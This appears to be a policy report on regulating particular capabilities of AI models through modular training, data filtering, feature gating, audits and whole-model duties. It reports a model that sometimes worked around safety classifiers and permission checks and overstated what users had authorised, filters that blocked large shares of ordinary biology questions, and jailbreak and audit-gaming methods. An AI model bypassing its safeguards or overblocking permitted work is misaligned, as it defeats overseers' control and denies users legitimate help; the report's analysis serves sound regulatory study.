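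The measured side effects were very small. Adding the modules for several puzzles to one model together did not change its predictions on about a million tokens of unrelated text or its answers to 15,845 questions from other tests. Of 45 modules tested individually, four had side effects. The worst changed the model's most likely next token in 44 of every 10,000 positions, and another lowered a score for following instructions by 2.2 points. Five of the 50 attempts produced no module.

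All these tasks have an exact procedure that an agent can write down, and most of the prompts followed a fixed template. Knowledge of virology has neither property, so the method is unlikely to help there soon. The method would be more useful for a narrow function with clear rules, such as calculating a dose from a patient's weight. A regulator could then inspect that module separately, although the rest of the model would still have to recognise when to use it.

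### What a law could require before training

If GRAM worked in commercial models, a regulator could treat virology much more like web search. A law could require a company to keep the virology module off for the general public. The company's records would show which modules were on for each request, and an inspector could test the model with the module on and off. Engineers could also change the module without retraining the core.

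No company is known to offer a model built this way. Anthropic states that it has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from AE Studio, which led the research, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named GRAM as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The developer would delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. Amodei's endorsement does not show that the method works at that scale.

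Data filtering is closer to current practice. O'Brien and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the developers that had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data by 2025. But none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. The first obligation could therefore be to disclose these details, which companies could do without changing how they train their models.

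A legislature that required developers to build in separation would have to name the subjects before training begins. If it added a subject afterwards, the company could comply only by training another model or by using unlearning, with all its weaknesses. A sensible law would therefore apply new subjects only to models whose training starts after a certain date.

The company would also have to label its data, and the labels would in effect define the regulated capability. If "virology" included every paper that mentions a pathogen, the public version would lose much useful medical knowledge. If it included only papers about making viruses more dangerous, the core might learn enough from other papers to work out what those papers contain. The regulator would need to examine the labelling rules as well as the finished model.

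Some subjects may be too entangled for a duty of this kind. A regulator could get an early indication of this by having researchers train small models with and without the subject. A score like Lisp's 0.07 would suggest that the subject can be separated, while one like cybersecurity's 0.76 would suggest that removing labelled text achieves much less. The results might not hold for larger models, since the scores changed with size, but the experiment would cost far less than discovering the problem in a commercial model.

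It is also unclear whether the separation would last through the rest of a commercial model's training. Roland and colleagues tested their models after pre-training only, by measuring how well the models predicted text. They don't know whether the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot would strengthen or weaken the separation. The largest model they tested had 5 billion weights, and they have not shown that the method works at the scale of leading commercial models.

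For an open-weight model, the removed module would itself be a security risk. If someone stole and published it, anyone with the matching core could restore the capability without retraining. The company would have to guard the module as carefully as it guards the weights of its most dangerous models, or destroy it.

As with unlearning, a user could still supply the missing virology in the prompt. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues also posted their results on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter argues that removal is still worthwhile. The user would have to supply a large amount of technical text, and a company running the model on its own servers could notice this and intervene before the model answered.

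## Gating the feature when the model is in use

A company can also leave a capability in the weights and use software around the model to control who has access to it. This is called feature gating. The company can change a gate in days or weeks, apply it to one subject or one group of customers, and remove it later.

### From the prompt to the answer

A virology question can meet several gates on its way through a chatbot. The table lists them roughly in order.

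| Gate | Where it acts | What it changes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Before the conversation | Which safeguards apply to the account | Someone borrows an account, or the company approves the wrong person |
| Limit by country or subscription | Before the user reaches the feature | Who can use the feature | Users disguise their location, or find the same feature in another product |
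| Input classifier | Between the prompt and the model | Whether the model answers | Users disguise harmful requests, and the filter blocks harmless ones |
| Refusal training | Inside the model | How readily the model complies | Jailbreaks and fine-tuning |
| Switching off a tool | When the model would make a tool call | Whether the model can get live information | The model answers from memory |
| Output classifier | Between the model and the user | Whether the user sees the reply | Users split a harmful task into pieces that look harmless |

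Only refusal training changes the weights, and it leaves most of the knowledge in place. How well it works also varies from model to model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its other recent models, and accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A company that relies on refusals therefore has to retest them with every release.

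### Switching off search and switching off virology

Turning off a search tool is the cleanest gate, although, as with the election question, the model can still answer from memory.

Website owners can ask for a narrower gate that limits what the model receives. A conduct rule that the CMA proposed for Google would let publishers withhold their pages from AI answers. Publishers normally make this choice with a line of code that Google's crawler reads. Google's older "nosnippet" tag keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews, but it also removes the preview under the ordinary search result, so a publisher that uses it can lose visitors. A separate control lets the search engine keep the page in its results without passing the text to the model.

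This enforces the publisher's choice well for retrieved text, but it does not remove anything the model learned from the page in training. The model can also still retrieve another site's summary of the same story.

Virology has no equivalent of the search tool, so gating it depends on how well a filter recognises the subject. In Anthropic's products, when the filter stops the best model from answering a virology question, a less capable model usually replies instead, so the public still gets help with virology.

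### Limits by country, subscription and nationality

X tried several of these limits in January 2026 in response to sexualised images people had made with Grok. It first restricted Grok's image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. A payment record makes an abuser easier to trace, but it does not prevent the abuse. The British government complained that X had turned making unlawful images into a premium service.

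On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. It also blocked the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued the investigation into X that it had opened two days earlier. X's announced measures applied to Grok within the social network, so they may not have covered the standalone app.

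A limit also fails if the company can't tell whom it applies to, and it can turn into a ban on the whole product. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship.

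### One model under two names

The clearest commercial example of gating is a pair of Anthropic products that *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

Anthropic explains how the cybersecurity gate worked in the previous version, Fable 5.1:

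1. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activations, screens every conversation for signs of cybersecurity work.
2. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it.
3. The system combines the two verdicts and decides whether to block.
4. On most interfaces, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers a blocked request.

The first step has to use little compute per request because it runs on all traffic, while the second runs on only a small part of that traffic and can be slower and more thorough.

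In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 with its safeguards off wrote working exploits for an old version of Firefox in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. With the safeguards on, the classifiers fired in all the cybersecurity tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that releasing Fable 5.1 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 already did.

A regulator could adopt this precise standard, for example by requiring that the public version of a model perform no better on a set of dangerous tasks than a model already on the market. But that comparison holds only while the gate works, and a user who got past it would have a much stronger tool.

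The filter also has to separate dangerous cybersecurity work from safe work. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that most companies distribute. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This is a sensible but imperfect proxy, since anyone can read open-source code, and a hospital that wants to check a program it bought may have only the compiled version.

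### How often the filters are wrong

A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a legitimate one. Moving its threshold usually reduces one error and increases the other.

In Anthropic's published results, few harmful requests get through. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top score on the company's own set of harmful cybersecurity examples. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic reported that the model had complied with none of an outside tester's harmful single requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. More than 1,000 hours of work in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks probably can't be ruled out.

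Amazon researchers found a smaller gap within days of the launch. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led to the US government's export controls. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

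Data on how filters affect legitimate requests are much less complete. At launch, Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests the filters were meant to catch, so it isn't a false-positive rate. It is also averaged over all sessions, most of which have nothing to do with biology or hacking, while the burden fell on people who work in those subjects.

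An unsigned and undated test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives a better idea of what they experienced. It put 120 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark to Fable 5, 15 in each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them, or 36%:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
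| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One blocked question asked about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, including the ones on virology. The filter blocked school biology more often than virology, a difference emphasized in the test's summary, but with 15 questions on each, it could be chance. The finding that the filter blocked a great deal of ordinary biology is much more secure. It also fits Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner.

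Anthropic then narrowed the filter by rewriting the rules that define the restricted subject, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, these changes reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted. In November, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks and 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

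Fewer blocks could also mean that a filter misses more harmful requests. Anthropic states that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, but a regulator would need both error rates, measured at the same threshold, to confirm this.

### Why most blocked users are innocent

Even an accurate filter will mostly block innocent people if attackers are rare. Let *p* be the share of conversations that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of other conversations that it blocks by mistake. Then

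malicious share of blocked conversations = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations in a day, 100 of them with people planning a cyberattack. If a filter catches 99% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it will stop 99 attackers and 9,999 other people, so about 1% of the blocked conversations are malicious. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter would block about ten innocent people for every attacker.

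A law should therefore not treat a block as evidence of wrongdoing or require companies to report every blocked user to the police. The arithmetic also helps explain why Anthropic sends blocked requests to another model instead of refusing them. The typical person affected is a student or a programmer, who at least gets an answer this way.

The filter gives less protection than its catch rate suggests, because attackers can try again. If each disguised request had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent. A filter that catches a trick once will probably catch it again, but attackers also learn from their failures. Companies can look for accounts that trigger the filter repeatedly. Partly for this purpose, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days,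 including traffic from business customers. The gate therefore reduces privacy for everyone who uses the model, most of whom will never ask about hacking.

Hiding a gate makes it harder to probe. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's apology for launching Fable 5 with some safeguards that users could not see. The company had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly, with very few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, so it expected to block more harmless requests while it improved them. Anthropic was right to reverse the decision, because a customer who does not know that a safeguard has intervened can't complain about it and may blame the model or their own work for a poor result.

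### Checking who the user is

Tiered access reduces the harm to legitimate users by giving vetted people a looser filter. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, who apply for the level that suits their work. The company had earlier planned a biology programme that would remove the biology safeguards for approved researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones. A developer can therefore allow a customer one capability and restrict another, even if the two have not been separated in the model's weights.

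OpenAI has run a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, since February 2026. Individuals verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of a team. In April, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer security requests and offered it to the most trusted members. That approach serves these users from different weights, so OpenAI has to test and protect an additional model.

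An identity check shows who someone is, but that is only indirect evidence of what they will do. A qualified virologist could have bad intentions, and a thief could take over a security firm's account. Small organisations and independent researchers may also struggle to prove they are legitimate, although they do much of the work of finding software flaws.

Companies can reduce this problem by offering the capability through a product with a narrower purpose. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and tracks whether they have fixed them. This gives them the benefit of the model's skill at finding flaws, but not an open-ended conversation with it.

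### When the provider no longer runs the gates

Almost none of this carries over to an open-weight model, because whoever downloads the weights decides what software to run with them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that identity checks, filters on prompts and answers, and oversight of how customers use a model all depend on the developer's control of the model. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights.

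A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but anyone can easily disable it. Tse and colleagues still think the filter is worth including because it prevents accidents, deters unsophisticated users and gives other companies a starting point for their own safeguards.

As with unlearning, only one skilled team has to remove the protections and publish the result for others to run. The largest models need expensive hardware, which somewhat limits who can run them, but people can rent access from a hosting company.

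The decision to publish is therefore the developer's last effective gate. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone modifies the model maliciously, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, for example to vetted researchers first.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

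They argue that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in one behind a company's own access controls. Virology skills that would be tolerable behind Fable's filters might put an open-weight model in the red zone. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Security partners evaluated it first, then the company widened access through its own servers, and it published the weights last.

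After a developer publishes a model, gating is left to others. Sites that distribute the model can check who downloads it, and companies that host it can run filters and monitor use. These measures could reach many ordinary users, but someone can re-upload a modified copy, and Tse and colleagues note that such copies often lack the original restrictions on use. A duty that depends on gating would have to apply to hosting companies as well as developers, and would still not reach someone who runs a copy on private hardware.

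### Whether a gate satisfies a legal duty

The case for accepting gates is that they can achieve what most duties are meant to achieve. If a law aims to stop the public from getting a chatbot's help with cyberattacks, it matters little whether the skill remains in weights that the public can't access. Developers can also adjust a gate much faster than they can redo unlearning or data filtering. Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two weeks of the Amazon report, and reduced its biology blocks without training a new version of the model. Unlearning or data filtering would also deprive vaccine researchers of the model's virology knowledge, unless the company maintained a second model.

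The opposing view is that a gate only hides the capability. Anyone who steals the weights or finds a universal jailbreak gets all of it. A company can also loosen a filter quickly, under commercial pressure or by mistake. The model may also interfere with the gate. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

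These objections are strongest for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, because a single failure may be enough to cause one. They are weaker for capabilities such as giving advice on medicine doses, where a gate that works 99% of the time would prevent most of the harm. Theft of the model also matters less there, because few people would steal a model to get around a gate on medical advice.

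If a model stays on the company's servers, a gate should therefore be enough to meet a duty about what the service gives its users, but not to show that the model lacks the capability or to justify publishing the weights. If the capability is very dangerous, the law would also need to require strong protection of the weights, since anyone who obtained them could run the model without the gate.

A duty of this kind also has to allow for some failures. If every bypass were a breach, no company could comply, and regulators might react to trivial bypasses as they would to serious ones. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure, yet the response to it kept Fable 5 from all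 its users for more than two weeks. Anthropic has an interest in a lenient scale, so a regulator should set the scale itself. The regulator should also limit how many legitimate requests a company may block, because a company penalized only for missed attacks can avoid penalties by blocking harmless requests as well.

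## Checking compliance and spotting evasion

A law might require a chatbot's web search to give accurate answers about elections. An auditor who read only the answers that followed a search might find few errors, even if the model gave voters many wrong answers from memory. The audit therefore has to cover both kinds of answer and how often the model searches.

### An audit in five steps

An auditor could test such a duty like this:

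1. Write down which answers the duty covers, before seeing any results.
2. Have the company log every search, and every answer the model gives without one.
3. Put the same questions to the chatbot with search switched on, with it switched off, and with the choice left to the model.
4. Score all the answers against the same list of correct ones, and compare the harm that the wrong ones could do.
5. Repeat the test after each model update.

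The written boundary has to make clear whether the obligation applies in cases that a phrase like "answers that use web search" leaves open. For example, the model may answer a follow-up question from a page it retrieved two messages earlier, or the software may read a stored copy of a page or look up a polling place in a data feed.

The auditor also has to define an error, and two American studies show how much the results can depend on the definition. States United's *AI and Elections* checked whether factual claims were true, and found no false ones in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI in early 2026. But when the testers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out some of the declared candidates 88.9% of the time. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) used a stricter standard, counting an answer as incomplete if a voter who followed it could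 miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. It found that 29% of 900 English answers to ordinary voter questions were incomplete, outdated or wrong. The studies covered different states and chatbots, so the definition probably doesn't explain the whole difference in results.

The questions should ask about the same rule in several ways. Utah requires postal voters to give four digits of an identification number, but in 2026 a ballot without them could still count if election staff verified the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about postal voting and got 36 answers. Only 9 mentioned the four digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained that a ballot without them could still count.

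Repeating the test matters because a model can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that companies make many updates without announcing them, so the model that auditors are testing keeps changing. A law could require companies to announce updates, and the auditor could run a small set of questions every day to detect any they don't announce.

### Why the questions have to match

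Comparing searched and unsearched answers in the company's logs can be badly misleading, though it would take less work than the third step. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) put 783 questions about settled facts to four models. When GPT-5-mini could choose whether to search, it searched on 607 of them and got 76% of those right. It answered the other 176 from memory and got 94% right, which makes search look harmful.

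With search switched off, however, GPT-5-mini got only 40% of the 607 right. It had searched mainly on questions that it would otherwise have got wrong, and searching nearly doubled its accuracy on them. (Kale's figures for the larger models are less dependable. The paper gives GPT-5 an accuracy of 75.5% without search, but its own breakdown of the answers implies less than 47%.)

Kale also wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, such as who currently runs a company. GPT-5-mini searched on 87.5% of these, and the 36 answers it gave without searching were all wrong. An audit of only the answers that used a search would have found an error rate of about 22%, while the rate across all answers was 32%.

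### How much difference search makes

The benefit of search varies so much between subjects that an auditor can't rely on a figure measured on another subject. The benefit is large for recent news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models on multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories. With search, overall scores ranged from 69% for GPT-4o mini to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 89% to 97% with search and 51% to 61% without it, where guessing would give 20%. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which also tests recent news, turning off internet access lowered accuracy by 17 to 74.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

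For election rules, the closest evidence comes from answers that cited no sources, probably because the model did not search. De la Fuente and colleagues rated only a third of these complete, compared with 63% of all answers in English and Spanish. The comparison was not matched, so differences between the models or the questions may explain some of the gap.

Search can also help one model much more than another. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested knowledge of the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. Search raised GPT-5.4 Mini's score from 32.2% to 81.9% and made its answers 45 times as expensive. On one part of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 5.6 points, at 538 times the cost. The search fee is small, about a cent per search in Kale's tests, but a company with hundreds of millions of users still has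 a financial reason to search less, even if it isn't trying to evade a rule.

The logs can help explain the remaining errors. Suzgun and colleagues found that over 70% of errors arose because the chatbot retrieved the wrong source or nothing relevant. When it found the right page, it usually gave the right answer. An auditor who can see which pages the model read can therefore tell whether the company needs to fix the search or how the model uses the results.

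### A hypothetical audit

In this hypothetical example, an auditor asks a chatbot 400 election questions and lets the model decide when to search. It searches on 46% of them. The error rate is 10% with search and 20% without. Before the next audit, the company reduces searches to 30% of questions, and both error rates stay the same.

| | Searching on 46% | Searching on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with search | 184 | 120 |
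| Errors in those answers | 18.4 | 12 |
| Answers without search | 216 | 280 |
| Errors in those answers | 43.2 | 56 |
| Error rate inside the duty | 10% | 10% |
| Error rate for all answers | 15.4% | 17% |

The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall error rate = *s* × *e*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *e*₀

where *s* is the share of questions on which the model searches, *e*₁ is the error rate with search and *e*₀ is the error rate without it. A duty on search controls only *e*₁, and the company can make the overall result worse by lowering *s*. If the company reported the number of errors inside the duty instead of the rate, its record would even seem to improve by a third, from 18.4 errors to 12.

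The audited error rate can also fall if the company stops searching on the hardest questions. Suppose it stops searching on 64 questions, and their error rate rises from 20% to 40%. The error rate among answers still covered by the duty then drops from 10% to 4.7%, although no searched answer has become more accurate, and the overall error rate rises to 18.6%.

Matched questions let the auditor measure how many errors result from the routing decision, the model's choice of whether to search. In the original example, if the error rate with search is 10% for all 400 questions, searching every time would produce 40 errors. Leaving the choice to the model produces 61.6, so the decision not to search accounts for 21.6 of them. After the cut, that decision accounts for 28.

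The auditor should also track how often the model searches, because this gives an earlier warning than the error rate. Chance alone could easily move the overall error rate by 1.6 points between two samples of 400 questions. Reliably detecting a rise that small would take roughly 8,000 questions per audit, though fewer if the auditor reused the same ones. A fall in searching from 46% to 30% would be obvious with 400 questions.

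### Testing the product that people use

Many researchers test models through the developer interface, which lets a program send thousands of questions. The public uses the app or website, where the company may add instructions, filters and election safeguards. In November 2026, McQue reported for NPR on a test of chatbots' election information. Anthropic responded that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation, since they tested five of their six models that way.

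The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the public version is always better. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the developer interface and the public chatbot. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the developer interface, and changing the settings available to developers did not reliably close the gap. A result from one route may therefore not hold for the other. The study doesn't show which route gives voters better information, because the researchers tested general abilities, social bias and flattery, not election safeguards, and switched off web search where they could.

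Their procedure is a good model for an audit. They ran each question five times, each time in a new chat with personalisation turned off, and submitted it through both routes within seconds in case the model changed in between. But it was slow, because they asked only 150 questions every three hours to stay within the companies' limits. At that pace, an audit that asked 400 questions under three search conditions, five times each, would take five days of continuous testing.

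They also could not switch off search in Gemini. They could only tell it not to search, and a model may not follow that instruction. A regulator could remove both obstacles by requiring companies to give auditors a working search switch and a higher limit on the public version of the product.

### Where the evidence would come from under the DSA

Outsiders can run the matched questions, but only the company has the logs. Under Article 37 of the DSA, a very large search engine must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The auditors could examine how often ChatGPT searched when answering users' real election questions, which may differ a great deal from the test questions. The company chooses and pays these auditors, so a regulator should not rely on them alone.

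Vermeulen and Lemoine describe two ways researchers can get data. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request internal data. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using this provision to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) is open to a wider group of researchers but covers only data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. It is probably of limited use for studying ChatGPT, which gives most of its answers in private.

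Even limited access would be an improvement. When AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots on three German state elections in 2024, barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on every chatbot except Microsoft Copilot.

The Commission has the strongest powers. It can inspect a company's premises under Article 69, and under Article 72 it can order access to databases and algorithms and demand explanations of them. It could use these powers to check whether OpenAI had changed the instructions or training that affect when ChatGPT searches. The Commission would have a good case for examining decisions not to search, because they are part of how the search feature works. This would be true even if the designation, whose scope is disputed, excludes answers given without a search, as OpenAI might argue.

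As of early December 2026, no audit of ChatGPT under these rules exists. The duties begin in January 2027, and the first annual audit may not be finished until around the end of that year.

### Signs of evasion

A company can formally meet a duty while its service stays the same or even gets worse. The table lists four warning signs, each with a countermeasure and its drawback.

| Warning sign | Countermeasure | Cost |
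|---|---|---|
| The company renames a feature or presents it as something else | Define search by what the software does, such as fetching text from outside the model | The definition may also cover harmless functions, such as opening a user's own files |
| A function moves to another product | Put the same questions to all of the company's consumer products | The auditor has to repeat the whole test for each product, and the regulator may have no power over some of them |
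| The model searches less, or on different questions | Require the company to report searches by topic and explain large changes | Someone has to investigate each change, including the many with good reasons |
| A fix to one function makes another worse | Test neighbouring functions before and after each fix | The auditor needs many more questions, some of them secret, and releases may take longer |

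None of these signs proves bad intent. A company's system might search less because a new model knows more, in which case accuracy on the matched questions would not have fallen. The regulator should not respond by setting a minimum share of questions on which the system must search. A company could meet that minimum by searching on easy questions, which would cost money without helping users. A limit on the errors caused by not searching would be harder to game.

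Around 2 February 2026, partway through a test by States United, Google AI began answering many election questions with a list of links instead of a written summary. Before the change, 55.6% of its answers mentioned the state's official election website, but none of the link-only answers did. Summaries came back on a few days and then disappeared again. Spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still got summaries.

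When States United asked Google AI about the change, its response listed reasons that included reducing false answers and making search more profitable. A chatbot is an unreliable source on its maker's motives, so the real reason is unknown. But the case shows how a change can improve a score without helping the user. A list of links can't state the wrong registration deadline, so it counts as free of factual errors, but the voter still has to find the deadline. An audit that also recorded whether the voter got a usable answer would have shown the difference.

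Changing a model to fix one capability can damage others. After researchers pruned the weights behind harmful writing from a Llama model, it began refusing most harmless questions about financial advice. A company that retrained its model to search more on election questions should therefore also test it on subjects such as medicine and law. The auditor should keep some of the test questions secret, since a company that knew them all could train the model to pass.

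### How far a regulator can verify the result

An audit of a running model depends heavily on the company's honesty. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, assessed 20 ways of monitoring models in use, verifying what they do and enforcing rules on them. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of these, but Ansari concludes that they are ready only where the company running the model cooperates. A company could, for instance, lie about which model it is running. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater scored a sample of seven and agreed on five.

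The same problem affects search logs, which the company both creates and stores. An auditor can check them by sending questions from ordinary accounts that the company can't link to the auditor, saving the answers, and then asking for the log entries for those times. This check is cheap and catches missing or altered records, such as a log that shows no search for an answer that displayed web links, or an entry that names a different model from the one shown on screen. Using ordinary accounts also makes it harder for the company to give auditors better answers than other users get.

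Checking works less well when the company records everything accurately but has trained the model to search less. The regulator can see from the log how often the model answered from memory, and can use the matched questions to measure how many errors resulted. To find out whether the company intended this, the regulator would need its training records and internal messages, because it can't tell from the weights why they were changed.

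## When the duty should cover the whole model, the developer or the use

A duty on one function works badly if a regulator can't isolate the function, or if much of the harm happens outside it. Legislators can then regulate the whole model, its developer or particular uses of it. Laws of all three kinds exist, and each misses harms that another would cover.

### The EU's duties on whole models

The EU's AI Act has a class for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to it if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission's *Recital 111* defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

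That is hard to judge before release, so the Act uses computing power as a proxy. It presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers often estimate this number with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without text on dangerous biology had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. That takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than 1/400 of the threshold.

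The official count includes the computation a company uses to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model before release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The company can then argue that its model is still less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. A single feature such as web search could therefore help bring a whole model into the class.

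The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* sets out what the developer of such a model has to do:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and the power to make a company restrict or recall a model. The AI Office intends to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions fail. It may lack the staff to do much more than hold those discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power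 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Wang and colleagues object to computing thresholds because they can miss harmful systems that need little computing power, such as misinformation bots, and catch harmless ones that need a lot, such as climate models. The AI Act's threshold doesn't catch climate models because it applies only to general-purpose models. But it can still miss a dangerous small model, and the Commission can designate such a model only after noticing it.

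### How one capability can hold up a whole model

The classification depends on a model's overall capability, so skill at virology alone would not normally trigger it. But once a model is in the class, that one skill can determine whether the company may release it.

The details are in a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed it. Signatories must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

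Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company divides risks into tiers and plans which safeguards it will need at each. It runs quick tests throughout development and a full assessment before release. If a risk is unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows that the company then decides whether to go ahead with the whole model. If a model wrote harmless poems but also gave dangerous virology advice, the company could not go ahead with it until it had dealt with the virology risk.

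Security is the clearest reason for a duty on the whole model. The weights that store a model's virology knowledge also store everything else, so a company can't protect that knowledge from theft without protecting all the weights.

The safeguards can still be narrow. The code encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly weakening useful biomedical capabilities. A company could therefore meet a duty on the whole model partly by restricting access to one subject, as Anthropic does with Fable. This is often better than a law that prescribes the restriction, because the company remains responsible if the restriction fails.

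Two of the EU's exemptions take too little account of individual capabilities. Under the one in the code, a model needs no security measures if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The commitment does not specify whether the model must be inferior at everything, so it is unclear whether a model that is weaker overall but better at virology would be exempt.

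The other exemption covers people who modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Łucki and colleagues needed just ten examples to restore most of the biology knowledge that unlearning had hidden. Someone could do the same to a large open-weight model and stay far below the one-third threshold.

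### Regulating the developer

American states have placed their safety duties on companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, counts three states with laws that require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

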